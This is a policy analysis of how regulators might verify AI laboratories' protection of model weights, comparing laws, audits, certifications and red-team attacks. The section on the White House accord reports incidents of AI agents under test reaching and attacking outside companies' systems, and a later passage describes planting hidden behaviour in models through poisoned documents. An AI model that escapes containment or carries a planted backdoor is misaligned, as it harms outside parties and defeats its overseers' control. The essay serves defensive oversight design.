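The EU AI Act has the broadest security duty of these laws. It applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The act requires an "adequate" level of protection but doesn't define "adequate".

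The code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company can use the code to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to set a security goal stating which kinds of attackers its defenses should stop, which must include outside criminals and the company's own staff. An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, such as limiting who can access the weights, and for checking whether it has been met, such as outside security reviews and red-teaming.

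This is the only instrument in the table that combines both methods. But a signatory can largely decide how often it tests and how good the testers are, and it may replace listed measures with others that serve the same purpose. It doesn't have to publish what the testers reached.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market got extra time. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It first used that power on August 29, 2026, when it sent developers two sets of binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including outside evaluations of models and protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

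News reports have sometimes confused the safety and security requests with the copyright requests. Arab 48, for instance, reports that more than 30 companies were answering questions about their safety and security, but Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests. The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Receiving a request does not mean that a company broke the law.

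These requests assess compliance on paper. A developer has to produce documents, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It is building its own secure environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should make regulators less dependent on developers' claims about their models' abilities. But testing a model in the Commission's environment doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal that model from its developer.

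### California and New York rely on published promises

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by outsiders or its own people. The company must also follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

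SB 53 makes a developer's security promises enforceable but lets the developer choose them. Federal agencies have less freedom because they must choose their controls from NIST's catalogue. Under SB 53, a developer whose framework promises little can comply with weak security, while one that promises a lot breaks the law if it falls slightly short. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Customers and rival companies may push them to make stronger promises, since anyone can compare the published frameworks.

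SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to report that a spy had copied the weights of its best model. Other laws could still require disclosure, for example if the spy also took customers' personal data.

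New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York amended the act to align with California's law and, like that law, it requires a framework that covers cybersecurity for unreleased weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists greater transparency as the revised bill's purpose.

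New York is adding staff to enforce its version. A new office called DIGIT, within the state's financial regulator, will oversee the developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state has also set up a research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will independently evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. This could become a real outside check, because DIGIT will have technical help judging the quality of the frameworks. But reviewing a framework or evaluating a model is different from attacking the developer's network.

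California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors of AI companies. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have some reason to take part, because a court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

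AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers from that date. It also requires auditors to meet standards of independence. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job at an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

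### What Illinois' auditors will examine

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

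According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier Senate version, has an audit clause that doesn't mention penetration tests or red teams. The clause gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. But it lets the company restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the company's premises. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they suit an audit that consists mainly of reading documents and interviewing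 people.

Illinois auditors will also depend on the developer's own framework. If the developer commits to a red-team exercise every year, the auditor can check whether one took place and what happened to the findings. The auditor has much less to check if the developer promises only "industry-standard" protection. A company with weak defenses could therefore do well in an Illinois audit, as happened with Social Security's scores.

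In Illinois, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Senate version allowed redactions to protect the company's cybersecurity, so the findings most relevant to a break-in are the most likely to be removed. Inspectors general also withhold such details, but they have normally read them first. Illinois officials could judge a company's security from a report that omits its worst weaknesses.

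Fines in Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and New York's limits are the same. The EU's limit is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the $3 million fine would be

3 / 20,000 = 0.015 percent

of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. The state fines alone are unlikely to persuade a company of that size to spend heavily on security, though a bad audit could also cost it customers.

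### The White House accord and containment

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

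Under the accord, an outside party will assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is better than asking whether controls exist, and an evaluator could attack the controls to find out. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could also satisfy it with interviews and samples of old alerts. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards and accept that lawmakers may later want to make the steps compulsory.

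The accord's controls cover what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The concern about hacking comes from several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached and attacked outside companies' systems. These incidents are evidence about how well developers contain their own models, not how well they protect the weights from theft. Some defenses, such as tight limits on outgoing network traffic, help with both problems, but a laboratory could still handle one well and the other badly.

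### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Outsiders who want to judge a laboratory's security can't yet read an Illinois audit. They usually start with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two commercial compliance assessments whose certificates OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report rather than a certificate. The company describes the system it wants examined, and the accountant compares its controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way for a company to evaluate its controls but don't require it, and its status in FISMA evaluations is much the same.

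ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, lists 93 controls in its current edition. A company must state which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest. An outside certification body audits the management system and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with lighter audits in between. A good result means that the company identifies its risks, assigns people to deal with them, and reviews the outcome. Like Level 4 on the FISMA scale, this indicates a well-run process.

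Scope matters even more for AI laboratories than for federal agencies. Companies get these certificates mainly because business customers ask for them, so the certificates typically cover the products that handle customers' data and may not cover the computers that train an unreleased model. Customers can usually read the full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, but the public may see only a logo on a website.

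AI companies also hire penetration testers for their products and pay outsiders who report flaws. The companies often give customers summaries of the penetration tests on the same confidential terms. None of this replaces a detailed public account of an attack on a laboratory's own network, like CISA's account of SILENTSHIELD.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organization RAND, proposes a more demanding way to describe a laboratory's security. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably keep from stealing the weights.

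| Level | Attacker the system should probably stop | Approximate resources of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a dishonest insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
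| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's levels resemble the Pentagon's four tiers of attackers, but they describe what a defense should achieve rather than what a red team should imitate. The levels also avoid the main weakness of a FISMA rating, because a company that claims SL3 is making a claim about the attacks it can withstand rather than about its management.

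That claim is hard to check. A good red team could imitate ten specialists working for several months, since CISA's team spent five months inside one agency. But fully imitating an SL4 attacker would take about 100 people for a year, twice as many people as the Pentagon had as red-team operators about a decade ago. Anyone judging a laboratory against SL4 or SL5 will therefore have to rely partly on which controls it has.

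RAND suggested sets of controls for each security level, including outside red-teaming, and others have started to develop more detailed ones. The SL5 Task Force is working out what the highest level would require in practice. Separately, NIST proposed in 2025 to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue for AI systems and their developers. Such lists are useful to engineers because a security level alone doesn't specify which controls to install. But a company could implement every control on the SL3 list and still lose its model weights to the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop, for the same reasons that well-rated agencies lost control of their networks.

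A March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice also named RAND's SL3 as a minimum security goal. The final version dropped that level and had each company define its goal by naming the attackers it aims to defend against, which keeps RAND's idea but makes companies harder to compare.

### What the developers disclose themselves

Some developers published security commitments before any law required them. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a stricter security standard meant to protect the model's weights against most attackers outside governments. The company said the standard did not aim to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced state programs.

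Statements like these are more informative than a certificate because they say which attackers the company expects to stop. But they are still targets set by the company, and they don't show whether its defenses meet them. A developer could provide some evidence by disclosing how long its last red team worked, where the team started, and whether it reached any model weights, without describing the route it took.

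System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly describe what the model can do, how testers tried to misuse it, and which safeguards the company added. California lets developers use a system card to meet SB 53's transparency requirements, which include summaries of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part. A developer may add information about its security, but the law doesn't require it to say whether anyone has tried to break into its network or how far they got.

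### Looking for a matched pair among AI developers

A matched pair for a laboratory would need a current certificate and a successful attack or test within that certificate's scope. Three well-known incidents come close, but none has been shown to qualify.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but not the public. To compare this breach with a compliance result, someone would have to show that OpenAI held a certificate at the time and that it covered the employees' messaging system as well as the products sold to customers.

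In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen information about some of its business users, including names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. OpenAI said its own systems had not been breached. Certification audits examine how a company oversees its suppliers, so the theft is relevant to them. But, like the 2021 attack through USAID's mailing service, it is weak evidence about the customer's own defenses.

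The third case involves DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. This is the clearest failure of the three because an attacker would have needed very little skill to read the data. But it counts as a gap between a rating and a test only if a certificate covered that database.

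The scope problem also works in the companies' favor, because a break-in at a supplier or on an employee forum doesn't prove that an attacker could have reached the weights. A careful laboratory would protect its weights much better than its chat messages. Outsiders would need to know both the exact scope of the certificate and the route of the attack, and companies usually keep at least one confidential.

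## How should a regulator of AI laboratories combine audits and attacks?

A regulator could require AI developers to install particular safeguards, require them to withstand attacks, or do some of both. The most promising arrangement is to set minimum controls for every large developer, have auditors check them, and reserve attack tests for the systems that protect model weights. The regulator can then compare the testers' findings with the auditors' reports. Regulatory theory supports much of this, but the choice also depends on how often secure and insecure laboratories would pass each kind of assessment, which nobody knows.

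### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they govern. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A management-based rule makes the company study its own risks and write a plan, and usually also requires it to follow the plan. US meat and poultry plants, for example, must work out where contamination could enter their process, set a limit for each point, and decide in advance how to respond if they exceed it.

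Rules that prescribe a technology work best when companies are alike and their methods change slowly. Performance rules need a result that the government can measure at a reasonable cost. Management rules are for cases where neither condition holds.

AI security looks like such a case. A regulator can't directly count the attacks that would succeed against a laboratory, the way it can measure smoke from a chimney, and the laboratory's systems change constantly. California, New York and Illinois have in effect chosen management-based rules, since they require each developer to write and follow its own framework. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends this approach for AI risks in general, citing studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with mandatory prevention planning and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules.

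However, management rules can fail if planning becomes a formality. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the gains from such strategies were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main form of environmental protection. The Social Security Administration (SSA) had every program on the government's list while auditors were taking over its network. A regulator of AI laboratories therefore has reason to add firmer measures, and there are four main ways to do so.

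### Prescribed controls, checked by auditors

The regulator could publish a list of required controls and have auditors check each company against it every year. The list might include phishing-resistant logins for anyone with access to the model weights, approval by two people before anyone copies them, and limits on how much data can leave the servers that hold them.

The federal record supports this design. A competent auditor could have found several of the weaknesses that testers exploited in SILENTSHIELD, and multifactor authentication kept another CISA team out of one of its targets. A list also covers the whole company, shows managers what to buy, and makes violations easy to prove. Leading laboratories do fairly similar work on similar hardware, so differences between companies are a smaller problem than in most industries.

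*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close to this position. Under its proposal, companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights and training systems, and the requirements could become stricter and more codified as models grow more capable. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also want NIST to write detailed standards, but would keep them voluntary so that companies can choose protections that fit their risks. Government buyers could still use the standards as a benchmark.

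The fullest case for the auditing half comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a company can protect its public product well and leave its weight storage exposed. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one AI system, with limited internal information |
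| 2 | Months | Internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks designed to detect deliberate deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible. Below the top two, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch a company that lies. Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But their argument about scope is sound, and it fits what happened to federal agencies.

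Even a very good audit would probably miss some attack routes that combine several small weaknesses. A fixed list of controls also goes out of date quickly in this industry, so it should stick to basics that change slowly.

### A standard enforced by attacks

A regulator could instead require that a team of ten skilled attackers with $1 million and several months be unable to obtain a laboratory's model weights. The laboratory would choose its own defenses, and testers would check whether they met the requirement.

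This design directly addresses what the public cares about. A company can't satisfy it with paperwork, and a company that invents a cheaper or better defense can use that defense without waiting for the regulator to revise a list. Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules generally cost less than rules that prescribe technology when the government can measure results well. SSA would also have failed such a standard when its compliance scores were among the best in government.

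None of the proposals discussed here goes quite this far. RAND's security levels could serve as the standard, but RAND also recommends controls. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led attack exercises but don't set a pass mark. The closest precedent is the Air Force's fast track, where penetration testers' failure to break into a system could count towards approving it.

The main objection is that a test measures security poorly. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns that performance-based rules work badly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. His shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), lists four dangers, all of which apply here.

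Companies may cheat on performance standards, as Volkswagen did when it evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. They may also meet a standard while defeating its purpose, for example by guarding only the server that testers usually attack. The standard may leave out something important. Early US airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed endangered children and small adults. Similarly, a laboratory that has prepared only for outside hackers may be unable to stop a dishonest employee. Finally, performance standards don't prevent lawsuits, and a company that failed a test would surely dispute what the testers were allowed to do.

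Withstanding one attack proves very little, so passing a red-team test is a weak basis for a license. A failure is more useful because it reveals an attack route that the company can close.

### Attacks that check the auditors

A regulator could also audit every laboratory and attack only some of them, mainly to check whether the audits are reliable. After each attack, the regulator would list the weaknesses the testers used and look up what the auditor had said about each. An auditor that had recorded a control as working when it plainly wasn't would have to explain why, and would lose its accreditation if it repeatedly made such mistakes.

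This makes each test influence audits of clients that are never tested, because an auditor who knows that testers may follow has a reason to open old alerts and ask what staff did about them at every client. It also helps the auditor resist a client who wants a lenient report. Such checks matter because approved scanners can miss violations that they should catch, as they did in the payment-card experiment with BuggyCart, a shop with deliberate flaws.

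Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for AI laboratories. Brundage and colleagues come closest. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but they don't suggest using attacks to decide when it should.

A fair comparison can't treat a break-in alone as proof that the auditor was careless, since few auditors would have found the scanner error that CISA's team exploited in SILENTSHIELD. The small number of laboratories is a harder problem. If three firms audited six laboratories and the regulator attacked two a year, each auditor's work would be tested only once every 18 months on average. The regulator could collect more evidence by planting flaws in a copy of a laboratory's network and asking auditors to find them.

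### Minimum controls for everyone, attacks on the most valuable systems

In the fourth design, every large developer must implement a short list of basic controls, and testers attack only the systems whose loss would do the most harm. For an AI laboratory, these are the systems that store, train and run its most capable models.

Combining audits and attacks lets a regulator use each where it works best. The Pentagon's tests suggest that patching systems and configuring them correctly stops many low-skilled attackers, and auditors can check both across a whole company. Testers are scarce, so the regulator sends them to the systems a capable attacker would target. European financial supervisors already do roughly this. Ordinary security rules apply to all financial firms, and authorities select some for attack tests.

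Taken together, Banerjee and Aarne's proposals would combine NIST standards with government-led exercises. Participation would be voluntary at first, beginning with one or two companies and adding two or three more in the second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Coglianese and Crum's approach also allows for this combination. They accept targeted prescriptive rules alongside management-based ones and suggest that regulators could require red-teaming, although they mean adversarial testing of the AI tools rather than of the company's network.

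The company and the regulator may draw the boundary too tightly. Attackers often reach a valuable system through an unimportant one, so testers must be free to start with an ordinary employee's laptop or a forgotten web server. If they are, this design is the best of the four for AI laboratories, and the regulator can use the same tests to check the auditors at little extra cost.

### What each result is worth

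An illustrative calculation shows how much a regulator might learn from each kind of evidence. Call a laboratory "secure" if a well-funded criminal group could not steal its weights within a year. Suppose the regulator starts with a 20 percent belief that a given laboratory is secure. Suppose also that 90 percent of secure laboratories would earn a good audit rating, and so would 70 percent of insecure ones. After a good rating, the belief is

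(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24 percent.

Now suppose that 60 percent of secure laboratories would withstand a demanding attack test, but only 10 percent of insecure ones. (A secure laboratory can fail because the testers may get help that criminals wouldn't have, such as a start inside the network.) The same formula gives these results:

| Result | Chance if secure | Chance if insecure | Belief afterward |
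|---|---|---|---|
| Good rating | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Bad rating | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Withstood the test | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Failed the test | 40% | 90% | 10% |

With these numbers, a good rating barely raises the regulator's confidence that a laboratory is secure, while withstanding a test raises it a lot. But a bad rating lowers that confidence slightly more than a failed test does. This suggests auditing first, having badly rated laboratories fix their problems, and using the scarce testers on the rest. A laboratory that earned a good rating and then withstood the test would have about a 66 percent chance of being secure, if the two results are independent once we know whether the laboratory is secure.

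The federal record can inform some of these inputs. The 70 percent figure describes a lenient audit, and real ratings have varied a great deal in how easy they were to earn. In fiscal 2022, inspectors general rated 8 of 23 large civilian agencies effective, or 35 percent. If 20 percent of the agencies were secure and 90 percent of those passed, the pass rate among insecure agencies must have been

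(0.348 − 0.18) / 0.8 ≈ 21 percent,

and a good rating would raise the belief to about 52 percent. Accreditation is at the other extreme. About 96 percent of federal systems had it, so even if every secure system were among them, it would raise the belief only from 20 percent to 21. A strict audit can therefore be worth much more than the example suggests, and a certificate that almost everyone gets is worth almost nothing.

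The record provides less evidence about the tests. CISA's red teams usually gain control of an organization's Windows accounts, which fits the assumption that insecure organizations rarely withstand a test. But one team took over a poorly monitored network and never entered either of its two target systems, so the assumed 10 percent chance that an insecure organization withstands the test may be too low when the test has a specific target. If the chance were 30 percent, withstanding the test would raise the belief to only 33 percent.

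The other inputs are guesses. No study has tested a group of organizations known to be secure, so nothing supports the 60 percent figure in particular. The 20 percent starting belief is also a guess, because federal results don't show how many AI laboratories are secure.

### What the testers should attack, and as whom

The model weights are the obvious target, but testers do not have to take the real ones. The company can store a harmless file under the same protection, and the testers can try to copy it out. The file should be about as large as the weights, because weights are very large and limits on outgoing data may be one of the company's best defenses.

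A test of theft alone would be too narrow, because an intruder might prefer to alter a model without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They suggest splitting the work, since few teams are good at both breaking in and corrupting a model. Intelligence agencies' testers would try to reach the training systems, and specialist companies would start with access and try to corrupt a model. The companies should attack an isolated copy, because damage to a real training run could cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that using a copy makes the exercise less realistic.

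The testers should first imitate a well-funded criminal group and a dishonest employee. A team of ten can do that convincingly, and a laboratory that can't stop them doesn't need a harder test. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, so in one exercise the testers should start with the permissions the company gives its own agents. Only government testers are likely to know enough about the methods of foreign intelligence services to imitate them, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that companies may need help from their own country's security agencies to defend against those services.

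### Hiring, notice and frequency

The regulator should choose the testers and charge the laboratory for their work. A laboratory that hires its own testers has an incentive to choose a lenient team and a narrow scope. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern about auditors and call for new payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Government testers are the main alternative to private testers. Banerjee and Aarne cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to attack military networks and simulate attacks on critical infrastructure. The defenses proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of the organization that eventually became US Cyber Command. But a private company may reasonably hesitate to let an intelligence agency into its network, particularly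 if the company has many foreign customers. A mixed pool of accredited private testers and government specialists would give the regulator more choice.

Only a few people at the company should know about the test, and they should know only that it will happen within a period of several months. They need the power to stop it if something breaks.

Large European financial firms normally face an attack test every three years, which is not often enough for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold. Attack tests every year and after any major change, such as moving the model weights to a new data center, would be a reasonable start. Automated checks can cover the months between tests.

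### What to publish, and what to do after a failure

The proposals differ on secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share only anonymized lessons with other companies. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Companies and reviewers are already arguing over what independent reviews will make public, according to an October 2026 Reuters report cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

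If the regulator kept everything secret, outsiders couldn't match a rating to a test, just as readers of the Pentagon's reports can't. The regulator could publish a few facts about each named company without describing the testers' route: the kind of attacker, where the testers started, whether they reached the target, how long the defenders took to notice, and what share of the weaknesses the company has since repaired. It should wait to publish until the company has repaired the serious weaknesses.

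After a successful attack, the regulator should set a deadline for repairs and then have the company attacked again. It should not impose an automatic fine, and Europe's financial schemes don't impose one either. A company that invites a tough test deserves better treatment than one that avoids it. The regulator should reserve penalties for conduct the company controls, such as missing the deadline, hiding systems or warning its defenders about a test. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, advises regulators to consider large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely or costly.

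Coglianese and Lazer's model shows how large a penalty needs to be. In their notation, a company that has a plan gains or loses M by carrying it out, and expects a penalty P₂ if it doesn't. It carries out the plan when

M > −P₂.

If a repair costs $10 million more than it is worth to the company, M is −$10 million. Illinois' maximum fine of $3 million would not be enough to make the repair worthwhile, even if the company were certain to pay the fine otherwise. A regulator could instead bar the company from keeping new models on the affected system until the repair passes a retest. That ban would probably cost a leading developer far more than $10 million.

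### Where AI laboratories differ from federal agencies

The case for testing AI laboratories is stronger because few companies develop the most capable models. Federal agencies run thousands of systems, and testers reach only a small share of them, but a regulator could attack every leading laboratory each year. The government already has similar coverage in its tests of the models themselves. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Together with the existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these cover every major US frontier laboratory, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. These evaluations are voluntary and don't test how well a company guards its network. With so few laboratories,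 it will also take years to collect enough attack results to learn whether audit ratings predict them.

The case is also stronger because so much of a laboratory's value is in its weights. Testers therefore have a clear target, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which of an agency's databases matters most. A single failure would also do great harm, because no later repair would get stolen weights back, and a thief could spread an unsafeguarded copy widely, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. An average compliance score is a poor measure of that kind of risk. But the weights may not all be in one place. Brundage and colleagues mention custom versions that developers transfer to data centers their customers control, and a test of the main site would miss those.

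When a laboratory's systems change quickly, a regulator should rely less on any single test, because the laboratory may have replaced what the testers attacked before anyone reads the report. Audits have the same problem, and rules that require particular technology have it even more, so rapid change is mainly a reason to test more often. It is also a reason to measure how quickly defenders notice an intruder, since a good security team should outlast any one piece of equipment.

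Private ownership weakens the case, mostly for legal reasons. CISA is allowed to test civilian agencies without warning, but a regulator needs a law, a contract or the owner's consent before it attacks a private network. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has published doubts that the president can force laboratories into a review system for new models, and a compulsory attack on their networks is unlikely to be easier to justify. Congress could grant the authority. A House bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. Federal contracts could also require laboratories to accept attacks, but a company could avoid that requirement by giving up the government's business.

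A private owner has its own strong reason to protect the weights, since theft could wipe out an expensive lead over competitors. That might make laboratories more careful than agencies. But the owner doesn't bear all the harm a stolen model could do to other people, so it will probably spend less on security than the public would want.

### Cost, scarce testers, leaks and capture

Testing the leading laboratories would be affordable. Six companies signed the White House accord. If ten testers spent four months a year on each, the regulator would need

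6 × 10 × 4 / 12 = 20

full-time testers. At RAND's rough figure of $1 million for an attack by a criminal group, the yearly cost would be about $6 million, plus the companies' own time and repairs. This is small for companies that take in billions of dollars. Imitating a standard operation by a leading state agency would be another matter, at about 100 people for a year per laboratory, or 600 in all.

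The shortage of skilled testers is the more serious objection. Even the Pentagon has struggled to staff its red teams, so 20 good testers would be hard to find, and some would come from agencies or hospitals that also need them. Relying on audits alone wouldn't avoid the problem. When AVERI, the nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, launched in January 2026, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) identified finding enough qualified auditors as a difficulty. A regulator should start with two or three laboratories and expand as it trains people, even if this delays full coverage.

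A set of reports on how to break into every leading laboratory would be worth stealing, and the regulator's own network might well be easier to enter than the laboratories'. The regulator can keep the detailed reports at the companies and have inspectors read them there, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive audit material, and it can store only the outcome and the repair record on its own systems. The weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down, so the reports add risk mainly until the company repairs them.

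Capture, where a regulator or auditor comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent in an industry with so few employers. An expert who offends two or three laboratories may have offended half of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't pick a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. The waiting periods will put off some of the few people who can do the work. Rotating the testers may be easier, and it also brings in different methods.
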